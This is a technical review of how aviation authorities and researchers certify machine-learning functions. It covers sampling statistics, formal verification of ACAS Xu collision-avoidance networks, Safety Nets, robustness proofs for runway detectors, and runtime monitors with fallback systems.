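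The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to both the AI Act and the EU's basic aviation regulation. The adopted amendment postpones the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

On June 3, 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, with comments due by August 12. According to EASA (2026), it adds advanced automation, in which the human user may be absent, and further techniques such as reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning model learns by acting and receiving rewards. Its actions help determine which situations it encounters next, so successive training samples are not independent, and their distribution changes as the model learns. The usual bounds from training data therefore don't apply directly, but developers can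 still evaluate the finished model on independent flights or simulated runs.

*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities, contains the clearest recent statement of what EASA wants to know about data. EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works "safely and reliably within its declared operational domain", and for controls on how applicants collect, select and label data and on the data's quality and representativeness. Authorities should ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the operator will detect "data drift" after deployment. These questions address the "identically distributed" half of the assumption. An authority that wanted to know how many independent flights support a result would have to ask that as well.

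The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* describes EASA's framework and finds that the UK's current specifications for small airplanes also do not adequately cover learned systems.

### The American approach

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's 2024 roadmap starts with low-risk functions and with "learned" models, whose weights stay fixed in service. Where an existing method doesn't fit, the FAA and the applicant agree on another in a project-specific issue paper.

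Their main example is a function from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of a computationally intensive algorithm. Pilots can ignore the advice, and the function is rated DAL D. Collins described the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can show compliance.

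Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that existing processes can certify new learning algorithms if applicants provide enough supporting evidence. Their example supports a narrower conclusion, because it shows an agreed method of compliance, not an approved product. The function also avoids much of the sampling problem, because developers can presumably run the old algorithm to get the right answer for any input they choose, which nobody can do for a photograph of a runway. Since the FAA does not require a numerical safety calculation for minor failure conditions, the applicant may not have to turn test results into a failure probability.

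For more critical functions, the FAA's statistical expectations could matter more. In meetings with industry, it has named six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements for each model:

- precision, or how closely the outputs agree with the expected ones in the data;
- behavior inside and outside the ODD;
- expected error when the model is used for prediction;
- level of confidence, as a quantitative statistical assessment;
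- sensitivity to changes in the input;
- data completeness, meaning that the data cover the domain of valid inputs.

Data completeness concerns only which inputs are possible, not how often each occurs, and expected error depends on that frequency. The hypothetical runway detector that does badly in fog would have an expected error of about 25 in 1,000 on a test set split equally between fog and clear air, but about 2 in 1,000 at an airline with 2% fog. An applicant therefore also has to state an operational distribution. The confidence level depends on how many independent samples the test contains.

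### The joint standard

Both authorities want a standard they can each recognize, as they do DO-178C. The American engineering society SAE and the European standards body EUROCAE are writing one together, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the draft uses a W-shaped process and covers data quality, training, verification and implementation. The first edition is limited to levels C and D because the working group has not agreed on guidance for A or B.

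Bezzecchi and colleagues gave mid-2026 as the standard's publication date. By June, the target was December 2026, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026). EASA had worried that the standard would arrive too late for its rulemaking under the AI Act.

The FAA is concerned that the standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished one. The concern is reasonable because careful work can still produce a model that fails in snow. A learned model usually makes some known errors, so the FAA also needs to know how often they occur. But evaluating the finished model on samples relies more heavily on the iid assumption than reviewing the process does. If the standard changes as the FAA wants, applicants will have to explain more carefully where their test samples came from.

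The FAA and EASA are talking regularly. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that their leaders will jointly review certification pathways and flight deck automation. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect that manufacturers will have to do much of the certification work twice if the two authorities don't reach an agreement.

### The dispute over objectives that nobody can verify

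Christensen, Stefani and colleagues report that other researchers accept EASA's general process but argue that some objectives can only be verified empirically and others cannot be verified at all. Relying on empirical evidence is not a defect in itself, since flight tests are empirical too and a binomial limit from a good test set is a respectable result. The more serious criticism is of objectives that require developers to prove that something is absent, such as a gap in the data or an unintended behavior.

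Sampling can partly address data gaps. Suppose developers collect 3,000 independent records from real operation and find that the test set includes the conditions of every one. They can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 operational inputs come from conditions missing from the test set. Even if the model failed on all of those inputs, they would add less than 0.1 percentage points to its failure rate. The records need no labels, so an airline could collect them before the model enters service.

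This check works only for conditions that someone thought to record, and it requires the 3,000 records to be an iid sample of operation. The iid assumption therefore applies to the unlabeled records instead of the labeled test data. Unlabeled records are much cheaper to collect in large numbers, but it is no easier to make them independent.

Some papers describe EASA's position as stricter than it is. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* states that the guidelines "mandate" proof of completeness, although EASA presents the Concept Paper as preliminary guidance. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* quotes Cima and colleagues' remark that the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic", and takes this to mean that a trained network does not always give the same output for the same input.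 A network with fixed weights normally does, but the evidence that its outputs are right is statistical.

Explanations of a model's outputs, which EASA asks for in forms suited to pilots and to engineers, can't replace that evidence. An explanation may help a pilot notice that a particular output is wrong, but an authority can't learn from it how often outputs will be wrong.

EASA's general answer, in its September 2026 paper, is that the effort applicants put into assurance should be proportionate to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the system. EASA also wants authorities to consider data management, explanations, human oversight and the other parts of its framework together, and says that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". This approach is reasonable for an advisory function whose output a pilot can check. It is harder to apply to a major failure condition, where the limit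 stays at 1 in 100,000 flight hours and someone has to decide how much good data management can make up for missing test hours.

Conservative Bayesian inference can estimate how much testing good development evidence could save. Suppose such evidence makes an assessor 90% confident that a component fails no more than once in a million hours. If the assessor has no doubt that flight hours are independent, about 83,000 hours without a failure would give 95% confidence that the component meets the limit of one failure in 100,000 hours. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence would need about 327,000 hours. The stronger evidence could therefore cut testing by almost three-quarters, but learned aircraft functions do not yet have a service record that would show whether 90% confidence at the start is justified.

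## Can proof or exhaustive checking replace sampling?

Strong development evidence can shorten a test campaign, but the remaining tests still have to be a fair sample of operation. A proof about every input needs no sample. A dictionary without misprints gives every reader the right spelling, whichever words they look up. In the same way, if e(x) is 0 for every input x in some set D, all the terms for D drop out of Pai's sum Σ e(x) · P(x), whatever the probabilities P(x) are. Therefore

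P(failure) ≤ P(the input lies outside D)

If a proof or exhaustive check shows that a model is correct on every input in a set D, that result holds whatever order the inputs arrive in, even if they resemble each other closely or change with the seasons. If D is the whole operational design domain (ODD), the model can fail only outside the ODD. If D covers only part of the ODD, developers must estimate how often inputs fall in the rest, which again requires the operational distribution.

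A computer can run the model on every possible input if there are few enough of them. If there are too many, or they vary continuously, developers need formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers all of them at once.

### Carrying a range of inputs through a network

Many of these proofs concern networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use a tiny example with one input x, two hidden units and one output y:

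h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

The output y is the absolute value of x. Suppose x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and y must never exceed 1.5. A verifier can compute bounds for the whole range of x at once. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound holds for infinitely many inputs, but it is too wide to prove the requirement. The calculation treats the hidden units separately and allows both to equal 1 at once, which no x can cause.

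Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If x is at least 0, then h₂ is 0, and if x is at most 0, then h₁ is 0. In both cases y lies between 0 and 1, so the requirement holds for every x in the range.

Each case fixes which units are active and which output zero. Within a case the network is linear, and standard methods give exact answers quickly. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their proof converts any logic puzzle of a type known to be hard into a question about a ReLU network. It does this by combining expressions such as 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1. This expression equals 1 when at least one of the three variables is 1, and 0 otherwise.

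That is the worst case, and verifiers often do much better. They typically compute ranges first and split into cases only where the ranges are too wide. One such verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, won the field's yearly competition from 2021 to 2024, according to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024).

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

The best-known proofs concern ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its relative heading, both speeds, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. It outputs "clear of conflict" or advises a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The designers computed the advice in advance and stored it in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. Researchers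 therefore trained 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each to imitate the table. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, tries to prove a property of these networks by searching for an input that violates it. The program assigns a value to every unit, lets some values temporarily break the network's rules, and repairs them one by one. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. If all the values come to satisfy the rules, the program has found an input that violates the property. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property holds. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

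They checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (low scores are best) | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Violated in 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all |
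| If the intruder is near and comes from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated |

The proofs for the first property took about 110 hours. Katz and colleagues judged the violations of the second property acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The last violation was a real error, in which the network disagreed with the table.

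Engineers had earlier tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If those were independent and none had ended in failure, they would show a failure rate below 2 in a million for that mix of encounters. A Reluplex proof covers every input in the stated region, however rare. Its one technical weakness is that Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors but concede that this does not guarantee a correct result.

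### What the proved properties leave out

A network can satisfy these properties and still give a lot of wrong advice. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the table. The networks matched it in 92% to 99% of the states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where it calls for a turn. Some mismatches may be harmless, such as a strong turn in place of a weak one. An average over all states would have hidden the difference, because "clear of conflict" fills most of the table.

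Boniol and colleagues also checked the ten properties on the table itself, which has five parts, one for each previous advice. Four of the properties failed in at least one part. The researchers ask whether the table or the properties should count as the truth. These failures conflict only partly with the earlier proofs, because Katz and colleagues had proved one of the four properties on a single network, found another violated and got no answer on a third. The fourth concerns scores, which Boniol and colleagues' version of the table does not store, so they presumably checked a modified form of that property.

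Even correct advice at each moment may not prevent a collision, because the outcome also depends on how the aircraft move between one piece of advice and the next. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, started from every near collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and no vertical separation, and worked backward one second at a time to find which earlier states could have led to it. To keep the search finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. Even under these favorable conditions, they found encounters in which the aircraft collided while following the original networks' advice, without any rounding. When they limited the drone's speed more tightly, they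 could prove the rounded system safe.

### Safety Nets

A Safety Net takes the whole table as the requirement. A neural network reproduces most of the table, and a small lookup table stores the inputs that the network gets wrong. In operation, the system checks the lookup table first and uses the network only if the input isn't there.

Damour, de Grancey and colleagues introduced the idea in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). They divided the input space into boxes with table entries at the corners. For each box, a verifier tried to prove that the network's advice at every point inside matches the table's advice at one of the corners. Boxes without a proof went into the lookup table. A fast range-based tool settled the easy boxes in about 15 minutes, and Reluplex and a similar solver worked on the rest for 48 to 63 hours.

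This covers every input in a box, including those between table entries, but it takes a lot of computation. The researchers fixed both speeds and considered only aircraft with no vertical separation, which left 304,000 boxes. The full space has about 37 billion boxes. At the same rate, the slow solvers would need roughly 700 years to check them all, although many computers could share the work.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (August 2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues replaced the boxes with single points. They used two simplified open-source systems, one giving horizontal advice and the other vertical, and ran the networks on every grid point of both tables.

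| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system gives the table's advice at every grid point, even with a weaker network, though it then has to store more exceptions and is larger. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units gave the best results. Training them to output only the best advice, rather than scores for all the options, cut the number of exceptions at least tenfold, particularly for small networks.

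The test data doesn't have to be separate from the training data here, because the networks only have to memorize a known table. Christensen and colleagues therefore used the same data for training, validation and testing. They argue that this meets EASA's objective on generalization bounds with an error of exactly zero. They also write that no distribution shift can occur inside the ODD. Strictly, the mix of encounters can still change, but the change cannot cause errors if the advice is right at every grid point.

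### How much space does the network save?

Christensen and colleagues compare their results with the 4 GiB that a full table needs, and report reductions of almost three orders of magnitude for the horizontal system (a factor of about 860) and slightly more than one for the vertical system (about 18). But the tables they compressed are much smaller than 4 GiB. One byte can store the advice at one grid point, so a plain list without any network would take about 2.1 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. Both lists are smaller than the Safety Nets that replace them. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format for the exceptions would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, less than the one-byte list.

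The full systems are far larger. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a single part of the full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 in the simplified version. If a network still got 99.65% of them right, the exceptions would take up about 880 megabytes in the current format, more than the 512 megabytes of memory in a recent flight management computer. The real figure could be higher, since the full table is also more complicated. Christensen and colleagues say that their sizes are not estimates for a certified product.

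Boniol and colleagues compress the table without a neural network. They write each state as a string of bits and turn the table into a binary decision diagram, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about those bits in which identical parts appear only once. Each 944-megabyte part of the table shrinks to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes, and its advice is unchanged. The five diagrams together cover about 450 million states in 12 megabytes. They also make it simple to check a property, because a program can combine a diagram with the property and test whether any violating state remains.

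The diagrams omit the scores, which the full system needs when it must avoid several aircraft at once. The new Safety Nets also omit them, so they probably have the same limitation. Decision diagrams are the stronger candidate for this table, based on the published figures. A network may still be useful for a function too irregular for a compact diagram.

### Between the grid points

A network can be right at two neighboring grid points and wrong between them. Three ReLUs can produce a spike of any height that is zero at both points, so checking only the grid points would not reveal it.

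One solution is to round every input to the nearest grid point before it reaches the network. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes this for ACAS Xu, and Christensen and colleagues do the same. The network then receives only inputs that have been checked, and the method works for networks of any size or design.

Rounding can change which advice is appropriate. The original system interpolates between the scores of neighboring entries, so near the boundary between two kinds of advice it may choose differently from a system that rounds. The horizontal grid has 9-degree steps, so rounding can shift an angle by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 40,000 feet away, that moves its position sideways by about 3,100 feet. An authority would need evidence that such errors are harmless, and the check at the grid points doesn't provide it. Christensen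 and colleagues leave an extension to the continuous space for future work.

The table itself must also be right. Its designers calculated the expected cost of each piece of advice from a probabilistic model of aircraft motion and sensor uncertainty. If real intruders maneuver differently than the model assumes, the advice may no longer be the best available. If the network matches the table exactly, the sampling problem is removed for the network, but someone still has to compare the designers' assumptions with real traffic.

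### Why a runway detector has no table

Exhaustive checking requires a manageable number of inputs and a known right answer for each. The classifier that identifies LEDs, for example, receives only a current and a voltage. If each value has 12 bits, there are about 17 million possible inputs, and a computer could run the classifier on all of them. But it could not check the answers, because no table lists which device produces each pair of values, and two devices may produce the same pair.

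Camera images are too numerous to check exhaustively, and no formula picks out the ones that show a runway. A gray picture of only 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible versions, nearly all of them meaningless noise. A program that could reliably pick out the runway images would itself be a runway detector, and someone would have to prove it correct. Vidot and colleagues call this the problem of specifiability. They note that formal methods can verify well-defined properties, such as robustness to small changes, but "find the runway" is not well defined.

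Examining a network's internal features may help a little. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) separates the internal features of a landing network into those that describe geometry and those that reflect incidental style. If the output depended only on geometry, engineers would have some reason to expect it to stay accurate in unfamiliar light, but they would not have proof that the network finds every runway.

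### Proofs around sampled images

Researchers have therefore turned to local robustness, which means that the output stays the same for every input within a certain distance of a given one. Katz and colleagues checked this for five inputs to an ACAS Xu network. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds for a distance of 0.01 and about 4 hours for 0.1. For another, they proved robustness within 0.025 but found an input within 0.05 that changed the network's advice.

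For images, the distance usually limits how much the brightness of each pixel can change. That limit covers noise or a small change in lighting, but not camera movement. A slight turn of the camera can change a pixel on the edge of a white runway marking from white to black while the scene stays the same.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, a study by the aircraft company Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, prove robustness to camera movement. When a camera moves relative to a flat surface, a formula gives the point in the original picture from which each pixel of the new picture comes. The researchers calculate the brightness v of a pixel at two camera angles, a and b, and find a limit L on how fast it can change. The brightness at any angle between them is then at most

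(v(a) + v(b)) / 2 + L · |b − a| / 2

Suppose a pixel's brightness is 0.30 at 0 degrees and 0.34 at 1 degree, and can't change by more than 0.2 per degree. Then it can't exceed 0.42 between those angles. Calculating the brightness at more angles tightens this limit. The researchers turn these limits into straight-line bounds for every pixel, and a verifier carries the bounds through the network. The result covers every angle in the range, including those where they didn't calculate the brightness.

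Their method ran up to 89% faster than earlier work and gave bounds up to 7% tighter. They applied it to a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible, and found the classifier vulnerable to camera movement. They had reduced its images to 32 by 32 pixels. If an image that size spans 40 degrees, a runway 45 meters wide seen from 4 kilometers is only about half a pixel wide, so a practical detector would need much larger images. The method also assumes a known lens and no objects blocking the view. If the camera moves as well as turns, the scene must be flat, which is reasonable for a runway but not for the buildings and hills around it.

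Image networks are generally hard to verify because of their size. Levy and Perl consider exact verification impractical beyond a few thousand units. This is fair for solvers like Reluplex, but tools based on ranges can handle larger networks if the region around each image is small. Work on exact methods continues, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images.

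Other researchers verify networks that locate keypoints, such as runway corners, from which a landing system calculates the aircraft's position. Bougacha and colleagues report that Kouvaros and others have obtained robustness guarantees for such networks. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) considers requirements on several keypoints together. This is useful because shifting all four corners in one direction affects the calculated position differently from shifting them by the same amounts in opposite directions.

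All these proofs start from particular images, so developers again have to choose which images to use. Suppose they take one image from each of 300 independent approaches and prove robustness around every one. The failure-free bound then gives 95% confidence that the proof would succeed for more than 99% of images in operation, but only if the 300 images are an iid sample of operation.

Local proofs rule out isolated glitches near the sampled images, which tests could easily miss. They don't show that the model's answer is right, since even a classifier that reports a runway in every picture is perfectly robust.

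Some researchers try to supply the missing specification by using a mathematical model to generate the image from the aircraft's position. The right answer is then known for every image, and a verifier can check every position in a range instead of only a set of photographs. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) uses such geometric models to estimate position. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) covers the whole control loop, in which each output affects the next image. Such a proof applies to the images the mathematical model can generate. To rely on it for a real camera, developers must check the generated images against real flights, as they would for any simulator.

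## Can monitors and backup systems make up for what tests cannot show?

Proofs about a camera model cover only small regions around sampled images, so developers must expect some wrong outputs in service. They can still try to design the aircraft so that a wrong output does no harm. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three cases by how the model's error rate compares with the risk allowed for the system.

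| Model's error rate | Main source of risk | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|
| Far above the acceptable risk | The model's errors | A safeguard, independent of the model, that filters out its errors |
| About the same | Model errors and engineering mistakes together | Development to the usual standards, with both sources of risk within the limit; the model's output may then lead directly to the hazard, subject to the usual protection against multiple faults |
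| Far below it | Engineering mistakes | Existing standards |

Runway detectors that fail on 20% of images are clearly in the top row, where more careful coding would barely help. Safety Nets, which match their table at every grid point, come closest to the bottom row.

The same model can belong in different rows depending on how it is used. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a car's pedestrian detector that fails once in 1,000 encounters. It fails 0.06 times per hour in a city with one encounter per minute, and 0.001 times per hour in the countryside with one encounter per hour. If the limit were one failure in 1,000 hours, the detector would just meet it in the countryside, but its failure rate in the city would be 60 times the limit. Developers therefore need a trustworthy failure rate for the intended operation even to decide whether they need a safeguard.

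### Keeping learned functions to minor tasks

The simplest safeguard is to use the model only where its errors matter little. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) argues that a learned component can already meet every applicable objective at development assurance level (DAL) D. The paper treats the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, from which programmers write the code. Nobody can trace those requirements to a purpose or show that tests cover them, but DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at level D. The high-level requirements are ordinary text, and developers test the finished code against them.

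They also explain why the usual coverage measures would be of little use at higher levels. A network runs through the same few loops of arithmetic for every input, so a single random test can execute all of its code.

This argument about compliance is convincing, but it doesn't remove the sampling problem. Developers still need a representative test set to check a high-level requirement that the component find 95% of signs. They need far fewer samples, though, and a pilot can catch many of the errors.

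The design assurance level a system needs depends on how the aircraft uses its output. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) assigns level D to a system that shows signs to the pilot, level C to one that warns the crew of a hazard or brakes automatically, and level B or A to one that steers an aircraft taxiing without a pilot.

### How a monitor changes the claim

A runtime monitor checks the model's inputs or outputs during operation and rejects those that the model should not be trusted with. The test result then has to hold only for the inputs that the monitor accepts:

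P(undetected error) = P(input accepted) × P(error, given that the input is accepted)

The hypothetical detector misses the runway in 1 of 1,000 clear images and 50 of 1,000 foggy ones. Suppose a monitor rejects 95% of foggy images and no clear ones, and the monitor's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's.

| Share of fog | Misses per 1,000 images, no monitor | Undetected misses per 1,000 images, with monitor | Images rejected |
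|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.9% |
| 20% | 10.8 | 1.3 | 19% |

The monitor makes the result much less sensitive to the weather, and so to errors in the estimated share of fog. An airline with ten times as much fog gets 1.3 undetected misses instead of 1.0. But the aircraft has to do without the detector in a fifth of images.

The benefit depends on the monitor's mistakes being unrelated to the detector's. If the 5% of foggy images that the monitor accepts were exactly the 5% in which the detector misses the runway, the monitor would catch none of the 10.8 misses and would reject only foggy images that the detector handled correctly.

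### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by what they check, and built one of each kind for their runway detector.

**Monitors of the design domain** compare measured conditions with the limits of the operational design domain (ODD). One such monitor uses the aircraft's distance from the runway, its vertical and lateral path angles, and its roll, pitch and yaw. It rejects an image if any of these values is out of range, for example if the lateral angle is more than 4 degrees. In an aircraft, satellite navigation and inertial sensors would supply the values.

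**Monitors of unfamiliar inputs** detect data unlike the training data, called out-of-distribution data. One such monitor calculates four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, amount of edge detail, and entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are. It fits a curve to each property's distribution in the training images and rejects any image with an extreme value.

**Monitors of the model itself** examine its internal values or its output. One such monitor records the values in the network's last layer for correct detections on the training images, groups them, and draws a box around each group. In operation, it rejects any detection whose values fall outside all the boxes. Other monitors use the model's confidence score, disagreement among several models, or implausible changes between frames, such as a runway that vanishes and reappears. *Mechanistic Interpretability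 for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* proposes checking whether the network's internal features contain the structure it needs to locate the runway, to complement monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs.

Each kind of monitor misses some problems. An image taken from a permitted position can still be too dark to use. Developers could brighten it automatically, but Cima and colleagues warn that it may then pass the brightness check while containing less information than a properly exposed picture. They also explain that checking a few properties can show that images don't follow the expected distribution but can't confirm that they do, because images with the expected brightness may be unusual in other ways.

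A model's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right. For example, it should be right on 70% of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 70%. Modern neural networks are often badly calibrated, according to Cima and colleagues. Developers can correct the scores using held-out data, but the correction is reliable only for inputs distributed like those data.

### What the monitors achieved in the landing experiment

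Dario and colleagues first tried the monitors on their 2,212 unaltered test images. They used three measures, each a share of the whole test set. Safety gain is the share of images that the detector got wrong and the monitor rejected. Residual hazard is the share that the detector got wrong and the monitor accepted. Availability cost is the share that the detector got right but the monitor rejected. The last column of the table follows from these three measures.

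| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Design domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model itself | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Design domain and model itself | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

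Together, the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images to do so. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted, hardly better than the 20.2% error rate without monitors.

The design-domain monitor rejected 20.5% of images and caught 4.6%, compared with 4.1% if it had rejected the same number at random. The monitor of unfamiliar inputs caught 4.1%, compared with 3.9% by chance. With so many images of each runway, neither difference means much. Only the monitor of the model itself did clearly better, catching nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would.

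Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined safety gain (9.7%) is close to the sum of their separate gains (12.7%). This is weak evidence that the monitors find different kinds of error, since three unrelated random monitors with the same rejection rates would together have caught 8.6%.

The monitor of unfamiliar inputs also rejected more images than one would expect from its design. Dario and colleagues give 1% as an example cutoff for extreme values. Cutting off 1% at both ends of all four properties would reject at most 8% of the training images, but the monitor rejected 19% of the test images. If they used that cutoff, the monitor's rejection rate more than doubled between the 22 training runways and the 79 new ones.

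The second experiment used the images altered to imitate weather and camera faults. The table gives the results for changes of medium severity.

| Change | Error rate without a monitor | Rejected by unfamiliar-input monitor | Error rate among the rest | Rejected by monitor of the model | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 45% | 98% | 29% | 22% | 41% |
| Defocus | 42% | 100% | none left | 21% | 41% |
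| Fog | 26% | 79% | 29% | 14% | 24% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 39% | 19% | 41% | 17% | 39% |
| Sensor noise | 60% | 100% | none left | 18% | 69% |

The monitor for unfamiliar inputs rejected every image with noise or defocus. It let through most images with frosted-glass blur, which evidently harms the detector more than it changes the four properties.

The monitor of the model did worst on noise, where it rejected 36% of the images that the detector got right and only 6% of those the detector got wrong. A likely reason is that it checks the detections the detector reports, so it has nothing to check when noise hides the runway and the detector reports nothing.

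Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate the three kinds, and judged the detector strictly. They say that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. They accept many rejections of the altered images because the conditions those images represent are rare. That reasoning works for a broken camera, but not for fog if the system is meant to help with landings in fog.

### Who tests the monitor?

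The main objection to monitors is that developers also use samples to estimate how many errors a monitor misses. Cima and colleagues say that a detector of unfamiliar inputs needs a statistical analysis similar to that of the model it protects, including an estimate of how likely the detector is to accept an unfamiliar input. Unfamiliar inputs are also the hardest to sample, because developers who had enough of them would have added them to the training data.

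Developers can test a monitor on altered images as a substitute, but the result depends on which alterations they think of. In the landing experiment, the monitor for unfamiliar inputs missed none of the errors caused by medium noise, so testing with that noise alone would have suggested that it caught every error. But it missed about 85% of the errors that occurred under medium frosted-glass blur.

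Suppose one flight in 1,000 meets unfamiliar conditions and the model always fails in them. To keep undetected failures from this source below 1 in 100,000 flights, the monitor must miss fewer than 1% of these unfamiliar flights. To show this with 95% confidence, developers need to test it on 300 such flights without a miss. Testing the whole system directly would take about 300,000 flights, about 300 of them in unfamiliar conditions. The monitor therefore doesn't reduce the number of unfamiliar flights needed, and it helps only if developers can obtain them without flying the other 299,700, for example by simulating them. The model's errors in familiar conditions still need separate evidence.

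Some monitors are simple enough to verify by conventional means, which is the best reply to the objection. For example, engineers can test or prove that a program rejects every lateral angle above 4 degrees. Such checks show that the monitor applies its rule correctly, but not that the rule separates good outputs from bad ones. In the landing experiment, the design-domain monitor applied a clear rule but was hardly better than chance at telling them apart.

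A monitor can avoid this weakness by checking the aircraft's behavior instead of the camera images. Cima and colleagues describe a system by Cofer and others in which a neural network follows the runway centerline during taxiing. The monitor stops the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show it too far off the line, if a conventional vision program's output differs significantly from the network's, or if another network flags the image as unfamiliar. The designers don't count the last check as a trusted safety component. The position check works whatever causes the deviation, so it doesn't depend on predicting which images will make the network err. But it needs position data more precise than the safety margin, which is easier to get for taxiing than for landing.

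Other tasks have no simple check. To catch an aircraft that a traffic detector missed, a monitor would have to find the aircraft on its own. Cima and colleagues argue that if a monitor becomes that complex, engineers would probably get a more reliable system by improving the detector instead.

### The fallback must be safe too

When the monitor rejects an input, a backup has to take over. ASTM F3269-17, a standard for drones with complex functions, describes the usual arrangement, in which a safety monitor checks the complex function and operates a switch that hands control to a simpler recovery function. If engineers have fully verified the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, they may need less evidence for the complex function. In an example from the standard, the complex function is a human pilot, and the recovery function prevents the aircraft from hitting the ground. EASA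 did not recognize the standard as an acceptable means of compliance when Cima and colleagues wrote.

The total risk then has two parts:

P(hazard) ≤ P(undetected error) + P(rejection) × P(fallback fails, given a rejection)

If the monitor rejects one approach in ten and the limit is one hazard in 100,000 approaches, the fallback can fail at most once in 10,000 rejections, even if undetected errors cause no hazards. A monitor that raises many false alarms therefore needs a more reliable fallback.

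The fallback must also be this reliable in the conditions that caused the rejection. If the detector drops out in fog and the fallback is a pilot looking for the runway, the fog affects both. An instrument landing system would be a better fallback at airports that have one.

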